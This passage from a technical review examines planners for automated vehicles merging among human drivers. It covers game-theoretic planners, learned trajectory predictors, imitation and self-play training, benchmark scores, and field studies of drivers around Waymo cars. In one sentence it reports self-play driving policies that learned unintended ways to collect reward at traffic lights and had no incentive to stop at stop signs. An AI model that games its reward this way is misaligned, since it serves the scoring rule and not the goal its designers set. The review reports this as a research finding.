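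If the CAV is waiting and the driver is holding speed at the start, the potential is 3. It falls to −8 if only the CAV changes its action and to 0 if only the driver does, so neither changes and they never reach the outcome with a potential of 5. The method's solver also moves step by step from a starting guess, and could get stuck in the same way.

The researchers also argue that a unique best outcome prevents deadlock. But in the original merge, two outcomes share the highest potential of 3, so the players still cannot use the potential to decide who should go first.

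A second gap appears when drivers have different styles, because the planner uses the average of the two $\beta$ values for each pair of vehicles. Suppose one driver has a $\beta$ of 2 and the other 10, with all other weights equal to 1. The first driver considers an action that adds 4 to their own reward but reduces the shared reward by 1. Their payoff rises by $4 - 2 = 2$, so they take the action. With the average $\beta$ of 6, the planner's function changes by $4 - 6 = -2$, so the planner predicts that they won't take it.

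The function is then no longer a potential, so the plan that maximises it may not be an equilibrium. A driver may gain by departing from the plan, which the method was meant to rule out. Averaging unequal Shapley weights causes the same problem.

For differences in style, there is a simple repair. Dividing each vehicle's own reward by its $\beta$ gives

$$P = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\beta_i}\, r_i + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}$$

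which rises whenever any driver's payoff does. In the example, it changes by $4/2 - 1 = +1$, in the same direction as the driver's payoff. The Shapley weights would need a different solution, because their purpose is to make some vehicles count for more than others.

### Results in simulation and on a track

A planner may work well even if the theory behind it has gaps. Fang and colleagues ran 100 simulations at each penetration rate, with about eight vehicles in each simulation. A run succeeded if no vehicles collided and all of them cleared the junction within 40 s. They compared the method with six others, including rule-based planners and a game that assumes everyone cooperates.

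| Penetration rate | Success with both sets of weights updated | Success with neither updated | Runs with a collision | Runs with a collision, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 93% | 79% | 1% | 5–23% |
| 50% | 93% | 87% | 1% | 4–18% |
| 62.5% | 97% | 88% | 0% | 4–19% |
| 75% | 97% | 90% | 0% | 2–11% |
| 87.5% | 99% | 92% | 0% | 1–9% |
| 100% | 99% | 96% | 0% | 0% |

Updating both sets of weights helped most when there were many human drivers, as expected. The separate effect of estimating style is less clear. At a penetration rate of 62.5%, updating only the style weights gave a success rate of 86%, slightly below the 88% with no updates. At 100%, there are no human drivers whose style the planner could estimate, yet switching off the style updates still lowered success from 99% to 97%. A difference of that size is probably due to chance. Having no collisions in 100 runs also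 does not show that the method always avoids them, since the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The simulated drivers are a larger concern. They follow a Bayesian game with weights estimated from traffic at a junction in Shanghai, much like the drivers in the 2023 study. The method assumes that drivers maximise a payoff, and it was tested on simulated drivers who do. Fang and colleagues point out that many earlier studies used the Intelligent Driver Model, which made human drivers too orderly and other planners' results look too good. That criticism is fair, but their own choice may do the same for game-based planners. They also tested no penetration rate below 37.5%, which is far above the rate on any public road today.

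The researchers combined two or three real CAVs with simulated vehicles on a test track at Tongji University, for a total of five to twelve vehicles. The planner ran ten times a second. Most of the HDVs were simulated, but a person drove a real car in some tests.

In one test, two CAVs running a commercial company's software met a human driver at a junction. All three vehicles accelerated for about 8 s, then braked abruptly and stopped. The human driver left first. The CAVs did not move until their safety drivers took over, after about 24 s and 35 s.

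With the potential game, two CAVs, a human-driven car and three simulated HDVs cleared the junction without a deadlock. One of the simulated drivers kept accelerating, and the planner slowed a CAV to let it pass. Unlike the driver in the commercial test, the real human driver had a radio and received a recommended speed, which they were free to ignore. They began to accelerate, saw other vehicles approaching fast and then followed the recommendation. The improvement may therefore have come as much from telling the human about the CAVs' plans as from estimating driving styles.

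## Models of interaction learned from data

The planners described so far model the human driver with a hand-written equation and at most use recordings to set a few of its weights. A learned interaction model replaces the equation with a neural network, which often has millions of parameters, and trains it on recorded traffic or through practice in a simulator. Some planners combine such a network with a game-theoretic model, but most of the work takes one of four approaches.

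| Approach | Input | Training target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory prediction | Recent movements of all road users, road layout, traffic lights | What happened next in the recording | Possible future paths with probabilities |
| Imitation | The same | The recorded driver's next move | A move that the car carries out |
| Reinforcement learning | The current scene and a destination | The highest total reward | An action |
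| Conditional prediction | Recent movements and the planner's intended move | What the others did next, given what the car did | Future paths of the others for each plan |

### Predicting trajectories from recordings

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a predictor built at Waymo. It takes in 5 s of traffic history: the position, heading, speed and size of each road user, plus the road layout and the traffic lights. It then predicts the next 11 s for eight road users together. The network picks a small movement for each of them from a fixed list, adds these movements to the history and repeats:

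$$P(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(A_t \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

Here $S$ is the observed scene, $A_t$ the movements of all eight road users in step $t$, and $A_{<t}$ their movements in all earlier steps.

At each step, training compares the network's prediction with the recorded movement and applies a penalty of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the network gave to that movement. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues use the same quantity to measure surprise, so training minimizes the surprise of recorded traffic by their measure.

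In the merge, the network might predict a 60% chance that the human driver holds 25 m/s, a 30% chance that they slow down and a 10% chance that they speed up. These probabilities reflect the response delays of the recorded drivers. If those drivers began to brake about a second after a car moved over, the predicted drivers will tend to do so too, and 5 s of history usually includes whatever they were responding to. But the network has no parameter for delay, so an engineer cannot set it to 2 s to see what a slower driver would do.

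Driving style is hidden in the same way. The network may detect from the last few seconds that a driver keeps short gaps, or it may assign probabilities to several styles. In either case, it does not distinguish a driver who is unwilling to yield from one who is slow to respond.

### Imitating human drivers

An imitation model uses almost the same network, but a car carries out its output, so each move starts from where the last one left the car. Small errors therefore add up. Suppose the model chooses a move every 0.5 s and each move takes the car 5 cm too far to the left. After 8 s the car is 0.8 m off course. If it is 1.8 m wide and started in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it is now almost touching the line. Few recorded drivers were in that position, so the model has few examples to copy.

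*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) adds a second objection, causal confusion, in which a network learns a signal that accompanies an action instead of the action's cause. For example, drivers rarely change their acceleration from one tenth of a second to the next. A network that repeats the last acceleration will match most of a recording, but it will never start to brake for a merging car.

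Builders respond by continuing to train the model while it drives. In one method, the model proposes several likely moves, the program carries out the one that stays closest to the recording, and the model learns to recover from there. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) places a round of reinforcement learning between two rounds of this training. Ahmadi and colleagues also use reinforcement learning, but they do not reward closeness to the recorded path. They argue that swerving back to that path may not be the most realistic response once a simulated car has got into a dangerous situation.

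Both teams take their reward from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, the main test of simulated traffic. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, an entry receives 1 s of recorded traffic and must generate 32 versions of the next 8 s. The scoring covers speed, acceleration, distances, collisions and position on the road. For example, if the driver's speed in 8 of the 32 versions is in the same range as the recorded speed at that moment, the model gave the recorded speed a probability of roughly 25%. The realism score is a weighted average of such results and lies between 0 and 1.

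Top scores are now very close. Pei and colleagues reached 0.7858, ranking first when they submitted, and *AutoWorld* (2026) reached 0.7865 without reinforcement learning. *AutoWorld* lists 0.7814 for SMART, the 2024 imitation model that Pei and colleagues started from. SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025), but that study used the 2024 scoring, which Waymo has since changed. Waymo's *Challenges* page announces no formal competition for 2026, though the leaderboards remain open.

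A difference of 0.0007 is too small to matter for planning. The score is also less informative about models whose training rewarded it. Because it measures how often simulated drivers brake but not why, a model could score well even if its drivers brake at realistic moments for the wrong reasons.

Under the challenge's rules, the model of the other road users may use the automated vehicle's past positions but not its next move, so that the same simulated traffic can test later versions of the vehicle's software. This also stops a simulated driver from braking at the instant the automated vehicle decides to merge, but it guarantees a response delay of only one 0.1 s step. The model's input also covers only a short history, so a driver with a delay of 1.5 s may begin the simulation by responding to something that happened before the input starts.

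### Giving an imitation model a style setting

Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, give each simulated driver four adjustable numbers, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. During training, the method estimates these numbers from how the recorded driver scored on each of the four measures. An engineer can later set them by hand. Lu and colleagues note that the models ranked above theirs for realism don't offer this control.

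A raw score depends on both driving style and the difficulty of the scene, so the method subtracts the average for similar scenes. Suppose a driver at a busy junction scores −10 for safety where the average is −14, and a driver on an empty motorway scores −3 where the average is −2. Their adjusted scores are +4 and −1, so the first driver is more careful despite having the worse raw score.

Speed was easy to control because every moment of driving provides evidence about it. Safety was harder because most recorded drivers are far from a collision. An early version gave a safety label only to drivers within set distances of danger. Lu and colleagues could control safety to a useful degree only after they replaced those cut-offs with a gradual scale.

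They do not claim that the numbers show what a driver wants. The safety score falls when a car gets close to another or the time to collision becomes short, and both can happen because a driver responded late. The model would then record a driver who responds slowly as a risky one, the same confusion as in the aggressiveness index of Deng and colleagues.

### Reinforcement learning and self-play

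In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trying actions in a simulator instead of copying recorded moves. It receives rewards, for example +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, since the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves.

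In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on about 63 years of simulated driving in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

A policy trained against copies of itself can learn conventions that people do not share. The two-by-two merge has two equilibria, and self-play could settle on the one in which the car on the slip road always goes first. This works among copies but can cause a crash with a human driver who expects priority. Gigaflow, the 2025 system that demonstrated large-scale self-play for driving, addressed such problems with nine individually tuned reward terms and randomly varied simulations.

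Rewards can also cause simpler problems. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a map of a real city. These policies performed worse than Gigaflow on two benchmarks, learned unintended ways to collect reward at traffic lights, and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

Self-play has almost no response delay unless someone adds it. In the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues use, each car can choose a new action every 0.1 s. By the earlier gap formula, a CAV that enters 5 m/s slower than the car behind needs a gap of 5.5 m if that car responds after 0.1 s, and 10 m if its driver is a person who takes 1 s. A policy trained only with cars that respond this fast can therefore learn to enter gaps that are too short for human drivers.

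It would be easy to add a response delay by having the simulator give each car the scene from ten steps earlier as input, but this does not seem to be common practice.

Driving style is much easier to control. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) follow Gigaflow in giving the policy its reward weights as an extra input. Each simulated driver gets a random set of ten weights in training, so one network learns a range of styles. Setting the weights afterwards produces aggressive, normal or cautious traffic. Sisask and colleagues confirm that this method yields the intended variety. But the weights describe styles that engineers invented, which may not match the mix on real roads.

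### Does self-play work with unfamiliar drivers?

Distelzweig and colleagues tested planners in 1,000 demanding scenes with several kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, it scores up to 100 for driving quality.

| Surrounding traffic | Self-play planner | Rule-based planner | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
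| Self-play policy | 59 | 29 | 74 |
| Imitation model (SMART) | 47 | 30 | 63 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 45 | 24 | 57 |
| Replayed human drivers | 37 | 21 | 52 |
| Cautious self-play drivers | 40 | 8 | 39 |

They conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. The result with SMART supports this, because the self-play planner lost a fifth of its score and the rule-based one lost nothing. The fall from 59 to 37 is weaker evidence, because the rule-based planner, which had no training partners, also lost almost 30% of its score when replayed humans replaced self-play traffic. Replayed cars are harder for any planner, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

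Their remedy, shown in the last column, is to use the rule-based planner until none of its options is acceptable, then switch to the self-play policy. This helped with every kind of traffic in the table except cautious drivers, perhaps because slow traffic kept all the planners from reaching their goals in time.

Self-play, in which a model trains with copies of itself, may also matter less than its supporters expect. *DriveZero* (2026) compared it with training a single car in mixed simulated traffic and found no consistent advantage across six closed-loop evaluations, although self-play received twice as many training updates.

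### Keeping self-play close to human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues use a small amount of human data to steer self-play away from strange conventions. They first train a simple imitation model on the recordings and freeze it. Self-play then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{human model} \,\|\, \text{policy})$$

where the first term is the usual reinforcement-learning objective, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the human influence, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's choices differ from those of the human model. Suppose that in some situation the human model brakes 70% of the time and otherwise holds speed. A policy that brakes 10% of the time gets a penalty of 1.03 (times $\lambda$), while one that brakes 60% of the time gets only 0.02.

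They tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed their recorded movements.

| Training | Human data | Runs with a collision the policy caused | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with a human model | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| Imitation (SMART, fine-tuned while driving) | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The human data also made the driving calmer. The policy kept larger gaps and took 6.4 s on average to complete a scene instead of 3.8 s. The share of its collisions that changed a car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. The imitation model drove most realistically but had more than twice as many collisions, so resembling people and driving safely are partly separate goals.

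*TerraZero* objects that human data tie a policy to what people did in the recordings and limit what self-play can discover. However, Cornelisse and colleagues' policies drove much better than the human models they were anchored to, which suggests that self-play corrected some of those models' flaws. *SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large imitation model as the anchor, which requires far more data.

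Recorded drivers respond late, so the anchor may also pull a policy towards human response delays. The main results cover collisions, realism and pace but not response times, so it is unclear how much of the delay the policies reproduce. On the 200 most difficult scenes, the policies caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of runs. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were limited because they used replayed recordings and the Intelligent Driver Model as stand-ins for people.

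### Learned merging on motorways

Most self-play research concerns city streets. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for motorway speeds of up to 40 m/s, using synthetic traffic on 22 American road sections. Each simulated driver has a destination, a target speed, a vehicle type and a limit on how sharply it can change its acceleration, which together serve as a proxy for driving style.

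The policy was tested on 512 scenes from exiD, a set of recordings from busy German motorways. Each scene lasted 10 s and included at least one lane change. The policy reached its destination without causing a collision 96.3% of the time. An earlier self-play method designed for cities succeeded 26.6% of the time after training on the same synthetic traffic, and 43.7% with the new network design.

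This is a large improvement, but it is not yet evidence that the policy can merge among human drivers. The recordings supplied the starting positions, and then the policy drove the cars. The test did not mix CAVs with human drivers or include a data link. Qiu and colleagues add random noise to what the cars observe but do not mention a response delay.

Their reward rule penalises only the car behind in a rear-end collision, which made training more stable. But if a CAV cuts in 5 m ahead of another car and that car hits it, the CAV receives no penalty. Since its partners also respond almost at once, the CAV has little incentive to leave a gap that a human driver could cope with.

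### What would the driver do if the CAV went first?

A predictor trained on recordings can learn that cars slow down near merges without learning why. Suppose a data set contains 100 merges like the one in the example. The main-road drivers had already decided to make room in half of them and not to in the other half. The drivers on the slip road read the early signs correctly 90% of the time and chose accordingly.

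| | Main-road driver slowed | Main-road driver held speed |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car went ahead | 45 | 5 |
| Merging car went behind | 5 | 45 |

In this example, the merging car's choice had no effect on the other drivers. An ordinary predictor estimates that 50% of drivers slow down, while a predictor conditioned on the merging car's move estimates that 90% slow down when that car goes ahead. In the two-by-two game, merging is the better choice if the driver is at least 79% likely to yield, so a planner using the second predictor always merges. If the CAV went ahead in all 100 cases, however, half of the drivers would still hold speed.

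The 90% figure is a correlation, but the planner needs an estimate of how other drivers would respond to its actions. The recordings can also make assertive merging look less effective than it is, if people force their way in mostly when nobody will let them.

Giving the predictor more input reduces the problem. If the early sign was a slight drop in speed, the predictor can learn to rely on that instead of on the merging car's choice. It cannot do this for a flash of the headlights, because the position data do not include it. The cleanest solution is an experiment in which the CAV's choice does not depend on the driver, for example one where the choice is made at random in a driving simulator with real participants.

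Most predictors do not use the planner's move. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that benchmarks typically test predictions made without that move. Methods that use it have existed for several years, according to *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026). One earlier model labels one car in each pair as the influencer and the other as the reactor, and predicts the reactor's path from the influencer's.

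Such models must make identical predictions for two plans for as long as the plans are identical, a requirement that *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) calls causal consistency. Suppose the CAV accelerates for 3 s in both of its plans, then merges in one and drops back in the other. A model that takes the whole plan as input at once might predict that the driver brakes after 2 s only in the plan with the merge. The driver would then be responding to the merge before it happens, which is a negative response delay. Predicting step by step can prevent this, but it does not remove the bias in the table.

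*INTERACT* (2026) accepts that earlier conditional predictors, which trained one network both to predict and to plan, were less accurate than ordinary ones. It instead adapts SMART without retraining it. SMART generates traffic one move at a time, so a program can insert the CAV's intended move at each step and let the model continue from there. This preserves the model's accuracy on recorded traffic. But the model learned from people who went ahead mostly when they had room, so it may still predict that a driver will respond to the inserted move more cooperatively than a real driver would.

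### Does a lower prediction error mean better driving?

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording, usually by measuring the average distance between predicted and actual positions. In a closed-loop test, the model's output affects what happens next, and other road users react.

The size of a forecast error in metres can be a poor measure of how much the error matters for planning. In the merge, a forecast that the human driver will hold 25 m/s is off by the same distance, almost 20 m, whether the driver gently accelerates or brakes. Acceleration leaves the CAV with a gap of 8 m instead of 27.8 m, while braking leaves it with more room than it needed.

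Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, connected several predictors to two planners and ran them in 50 recorded scenes with close interactions. One planner plans for only the most likely future, and the other for several possible futures.

| Predictor | Average error on familiar data | Score, one future | Score, several futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the recording | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
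| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini (86% fewer parameters) | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Simple physics | 2.2–3.9 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

MTR-Mini ranked fifth of the six learned predictors in accuracy but gave the best driving with the second planner. Changing the planner affected driving more than changing the predictor. With the first planner, predictions that stayed consistent from one moment to the next also improved driving, because a forecast that keeps changing makes the car brake and accelerate repeatedly.

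The differences between learned predictors are small for a test of 50 scenes, where one collision changes the collision rate by 2 percentage points. The test was also only partly closed-loop, because the other cars replayed their recorded motion regardless of what the CAV did. A predictor therefore could not gain anything by correctly anticipating how a driver would respond to the CAV.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems. The distance between a system's path and the human driver's had a correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop performance. A negative correlation is expected, but with so few systems it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). An open-loop score that includes safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance.

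Baniodeh and colleagues reply that such comparisons mix different network designs, sizes and training goals. They kept the design the same and varied only the scale of training. As prediction improved, failures fell steadily in closed-loop simulations that included simulated drivers who could react. This is good evidence that better prediction helps within one design. However, they count a run as failed if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did, so their closed-loop measure partly rewards imitation too.

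Prediction error is therefore useful for improving a given system, but it is an unreliable way to choose between systems, especially when their errors differ by only a few centimetres. Bouzidi and colleagues note that just 8 cm separates the top 20 entries on a Waymo prediction leaderboard.

### What the recordings contain

The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which most of these studies use, has about 487,000 training scenes of 9.1 s each, or about 1,230 hours in total. Bouzidi and colleagues used over 1,300 hours of nuPlan data, and Baniodeh and colleagues used a far larger internal Waymo collection of 447,000 hours. The length of each scene also matters, because the CAV in the example takes 8.9 s to reach the merging point and the usual task of predicting 8 s from 1 s of history would end before then.

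Most recorded driving is uneventful, and near misses, which would reveal the most about response delay, are rare. Bouzidi and colleagues describe most nuPlan scenes as relatively trivial, with cars standing still or holding a constant speed. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner can score high on the most popular nuPlan benchmark just by following the lane and checking for collisions.

Supporters of self-play reply that a simulator can produce as many dangerous situations as anyone wants. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes two versions of a planner that start close to the edge of the road. The version trained by self-play slows down and steers back, while the one trained by imitation drifts off the road. Self-play often passes through such positions, which are rare in recordings. This is a good answer for recovering control of one's own car, but a weaker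 one for near misses with other drivers, because the simulator also has to model those drivers' response delay.

Recordings also contain few automated vehicles. Baniodeh and colleagues excluded all automated driving from their data. The remaining human-driven trips give a model good examples to copy but no evidence of how people respond to a car that drives itself. If people respond differently to such a car than to a human driver, a model trained on these trips will not predict the difference.

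The data also lacks radio messages between vehicles. Baniodeh and colleagues list only movements, road layout and traffic lights as inputs. In the cooperative lane change described earlier, where one CAV makes room for another ahead of a human driver, this data would show two cars adjusting their speeds but not the agreement between them. A model trained on this data could predict that a car will make room even when it has received no request.

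## How human drivers behave around automated vehicles

The games and learned models described so far assume that human drivers treat an automated vehicle the way they treat each other. That assumption fails if, for example, drivers cut in closer ahead of an automated vehicle or follow it at a different distance.

### Motion, knowledge and experience

A driver may behave differently around an automated vehicle because it moves differently, for example by holding a steadier speed. The driver may also recognise that the vehicle is automated and expect it to give way, or may have learned from earlier encounters how such vehicles behave.

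These effects have different consequences for a model trained on human traffic. If drivers respond only to how an automated car moves, the model can still work, because its input is motion and the car moves like an unusually smooth human driver. If drivers also respond to recognizing the car as automated, the model lacks an input, because positions and speeds don't show what a car looks like. If drivers' responses change with experience, any model will go out of date as people get used to the cars.

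Average driving behaviour can also change without any driver adapting. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, distinguishes drivers who adapt from those who only meet a different mix of vehicles. For example, if every driver kept 1.8 s behind a human-driven lorry and 1.4 s behind an automated one, raising the automated share of lorries from 20% to 60% would reduce the average time gap from 1.72 s to 1.56 s.

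### Following an automated car

Most experiments concern car-following. In an early one, drivers followed Texas A&M University's automated Chevrolet Bolt. They felt more comfortable behind it and kept shorter gaps, according to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024). Other researchers doubted that the car's motion was the cause and argued that drivers' reactions depend on how much they trust the technology.

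There is some evidence for both explanations. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) reviews an experiment by Mahdinia and colleagues in which nine drivers followed an automated car that either copied a human driver's speeds or used its own. The results suggested that automated vehicles can make the driver behind steadier, with lower crash risk and fuel consumption. The paper also reviews field experiments by Zhao and colleagues, in which people responded differently to an automated car only when they could see that it was automated.

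Recordings from Waymo's cars support the explanation based on motion. In *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, Lu, Tan and Zhang found that the basic mechanism of following stayed the same behind an automated car, although drivers reacted less strongly when slowing down. They drove more steadily, mainly because the car ahead varied its speed less, but their safety did not improve.

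*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* describes a Dutch field test in which 18 drivers encountered a "Wizard of Oz" car, which looks automated but has a hidden human driver. Participants accepted smaller gaps in front of it than in front of an ordinary car. Because a human was driving it, the difference probably came from their beliefs about the car. Chung and colleagues report that the test found no significant difference in car-following.

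Beliefs about automated vehicles may affect some drivers more than others. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports an online experiment with 36 drivers. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious about automated vehicles than about human-driven ones and were more likely to choose aggressive behaviour towards them. However, they were answering a questionnaire with no risk of a crash, so they may behave differently on the road.

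The cleanest design varies a car's appearance and motion independently. In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah did this in a driving simulator, where the car ahead looked either automated or human-driven and drove in either style. Changing the car's appearance while keeping its motion the same isolates the effect of knowing that it is automated, and the reverse isolates the effect of how it moves.

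### Response maps

Broaddus and colleagues call their formula for a driver's delayed response, described earlier, a response map. It is a weighted sum of recent positions:

$$u_h = w_h^\top x_h + w_{av}^\top x_{av} + b$$

Here $u_h$ is the driver's acceleration, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and $x_h$ and $x_{av}$ list the recent positions of the human's car and the automated car. The weights $w_h$ and $w_{av}$ and the constant $b$ come from the data.

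The 50 participants met three versions of the automated car at a junction. One always yielded, one never yielded, and one decided whether to yield using a neural network trained on encounters between people. The car matched its speed to the participant's so that both arrived at about the same time. The published counts differed between the versions.

| Automated car | Encounters | Human crossed first |
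|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |
| Decides as people do | 200 | 58% |
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |

Even when the car always yielded, people let it go first in about a quarter of encounters.

The maps also differed between versions of the automated car. In one layout, when the automated car crossed first, drivers braked as the yielding and human-like versions came close, but accelerated with the version that never yielded, apparently because it would soon be out of the way. Broaddus and colleagues conclude that an automated vehicle can influence a driver by changing its own behaviour, which is the assumption behind the game-based planners.

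The evidence for the maps themselves is weaker. Each map has about 240 weights, but Broaddus and colleagues fitted a separate one for each layout, version and crossing order, some from fewer than ten encounters. They consider the fit good because the mean squared error, which could be as high as 4, stayed below 1 in all 31 groups. However, a formula that always predicted zero acceleration would also have an error of no more than 1. Sorting encounters by who crossed first is also a problem, because people who let a yielding car go ahead may be unusually hesitant.

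The experiment shows that drivers respond to what an automated car does. The comparison did not include a person who drove the same way, so the experiment cannot show whether drivers would have responded differently to one.

### Lane changes around Waymo's cars

Chung and colleagues studied 7,636 lane changes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which records both Waymo's cars and the traffic around them. They used k-means clustering, which groups cases with similar values, to divide drivers into "cooperative" and "defective". They classified drivers changing lanes separately from drivers behind the gap being entered.

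Cooperative lane changers took 4.6 s on average, compared with 3.6 s for the others, turned less sharply and gained no speed. Waymo's cars counted as cooperative in 69.0% of their lane changes and human drivers in 57.9%. Among vehicles behind the gap that the lane changer moved into, 33.1% of Waymo's cars and 26.1% of human drivers counted as cooperative.

These figures compare the two kinds of driver. The published counts also show how people treat each kind, which a planner must take into account.

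| Human driver's role | Cooperative towards a human driver | Cooperative towards a Waymo car |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 56.9% of 5,397 | 61.4% of 1,706 |
| Behind the gap | 25.5% of 5,397 | 32.5% of 533 |

On this measure, people were slightly gentler with Waymo's cars than with each other. However, Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are open to interpretation. A "cooperative" driver behind the gap slowed by about 5 m/s and braked at up to 3 m/s². That driver could have been making room out of courtesy, reacting to a merging car that forced them to brake, or approaching a queue. Chung and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of method because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

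They also fitted a quantal response model and report that people chose more consistently when dealing with Waymo's cars. This is weak evidence, because doubling the model's consistency parameter and halving all the payoffs gives exactly the same predictions, so the data cannot determine the parameter separately from the scale of the payoffs.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used the same dataset and reached a less reassuring conclusion. It compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which the car behind was human-driven.

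| Measure | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The difference of 2 m is unlikely to be due to chance, and it was still 1.74 m in cases with similar speeds. The researchers suggest that drivers may exploit a car they expect to give way, or may correctly judge that it brakes reliably. The second explanation makes sense given response delay, because a slower car can safely enter a smaller gap ahead of a vehicle that responds almost at once.

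The cut-ins were also less dangerous than the gaps suggest. The car cutting in was typically 1.9 m/s faster than the Waymo car behind it, so the gap was growing and would regain the missing 2 m in about a second, although Alhuraish and colleagues describe drivers as approaching the Waymo car at a higher closing speed. The most extreme cut-ins, with gaps under 5 m, were rarer ahead of Waymo's cars.

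Some of the measurements are doubtful. For Waymo's cars, the median smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre is 12.1 m, but the median gap on entry is 7.58 m. This is impossible if both are measured from bumper to bumper, so one may be measured between the cars' centres. The median lane change also lasts only 0.6 s, barely above the detector's minimum of 0.5 s.

The two studies may both be right. Chung and colleagues' labels depend on how a driver moves rather than the size of the gap, and a driver can enter a short gap gently. Neither study can establish whether drivers reacted to a Waymo car's motion or to recognising it. Alhuraish and colleagues add that Waymo's cars keep a larger distance from the vehicle ahead, which may itself make short cut-ins possible.

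### What changes with experience

There is little evidence on how experience with automated vehicles changes the way people drive. The truck study cites a 2014 experiment in which drivers kept shorter gaps after driving near platoons of closely spaced vehicles. That short-term effect of seeing other vehicles keep short gaps is weak evidence of how people drive after sharing a city with robotaxis for years. The Waymo dataset dates from 2021 or earlier, when few drivers had that experience.

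Chung and colleagues simulated long-term behaviour by placing 400 vehicles on a grid. Each vehicle repeatedly played lane-changing games with its neighbours, with payoffs from the fitted model, and tended to copy a neighbour of its own type that was doing better. Cooperation increased over time at penetration rates of 20%, 50% and 80%. This may be partly because few lane changes were social dilemmas, in which both sides do better by cooperating but one has a reason not to. Only about 4% of cases were social dilemmas for the lane changer, and 11% for the driver behind.

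This is a prediction based on estimated payoffs and an assumption about how drivers learn. Real drivers see how another driver's lane change went but rarely find out what that driver gained from it. To measure adaptation, researchers would need to follow the same drivers over time while automated vehicles become common around them.

### Song's argument about cut-ins

By contrast, Song (2026) predicts in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* that drivers will learn that a CAV always gives way and will cut into gaps they would leave for a human driver. The resulting braking would reduce the road's capacity.

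Song's argument starts with a Stackelberg game in which the human driver acts first. The driver values speed and dislikes both effort and risk. Song assumes the driver knows for certain that a CAV will brake to restore a safe gap, but expects another human driver to hold speed. In a simulation with payoffs Song chose, the driver cuts in ahead of a CAV when the gap is at least 12 m, but needs about 23 m to cut in ahead of a human. Song calls the range between these values the exploitation window.

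The window follows almost directly from the assumptions. If a driver is sure that one car will brake and the other will not, the driver must accept a smaller gap ahead of the car that will brake. The simulation adds only how much smaller that gap is.

Song then moves from single drivers to traffic as a whole. In an existing model of lane-changing by Wen-Long Jin, each lane change temporarily takes up extra room, so traffic flows as if it were denser than it is:

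$$q = \rho\,V\big((1+\epsilon)\rho\big)$$

Here $q$ is the flow in vehicles per hour, $\rho$ the density and $V$ the traffic speed at a given density. The extra density $\epsilon$ represents the disturbance from lane changes. If $\epsilon$ is constant, capacity falls to $1/(1+\epsilon)$ of its original value, so an $\epsilon$ of 0.08 reduces capacity by about 7%.

The part of $\epsilon$ that comes from exploiting CAVs is proportional to

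$$m(1-m)\,P\,t$$

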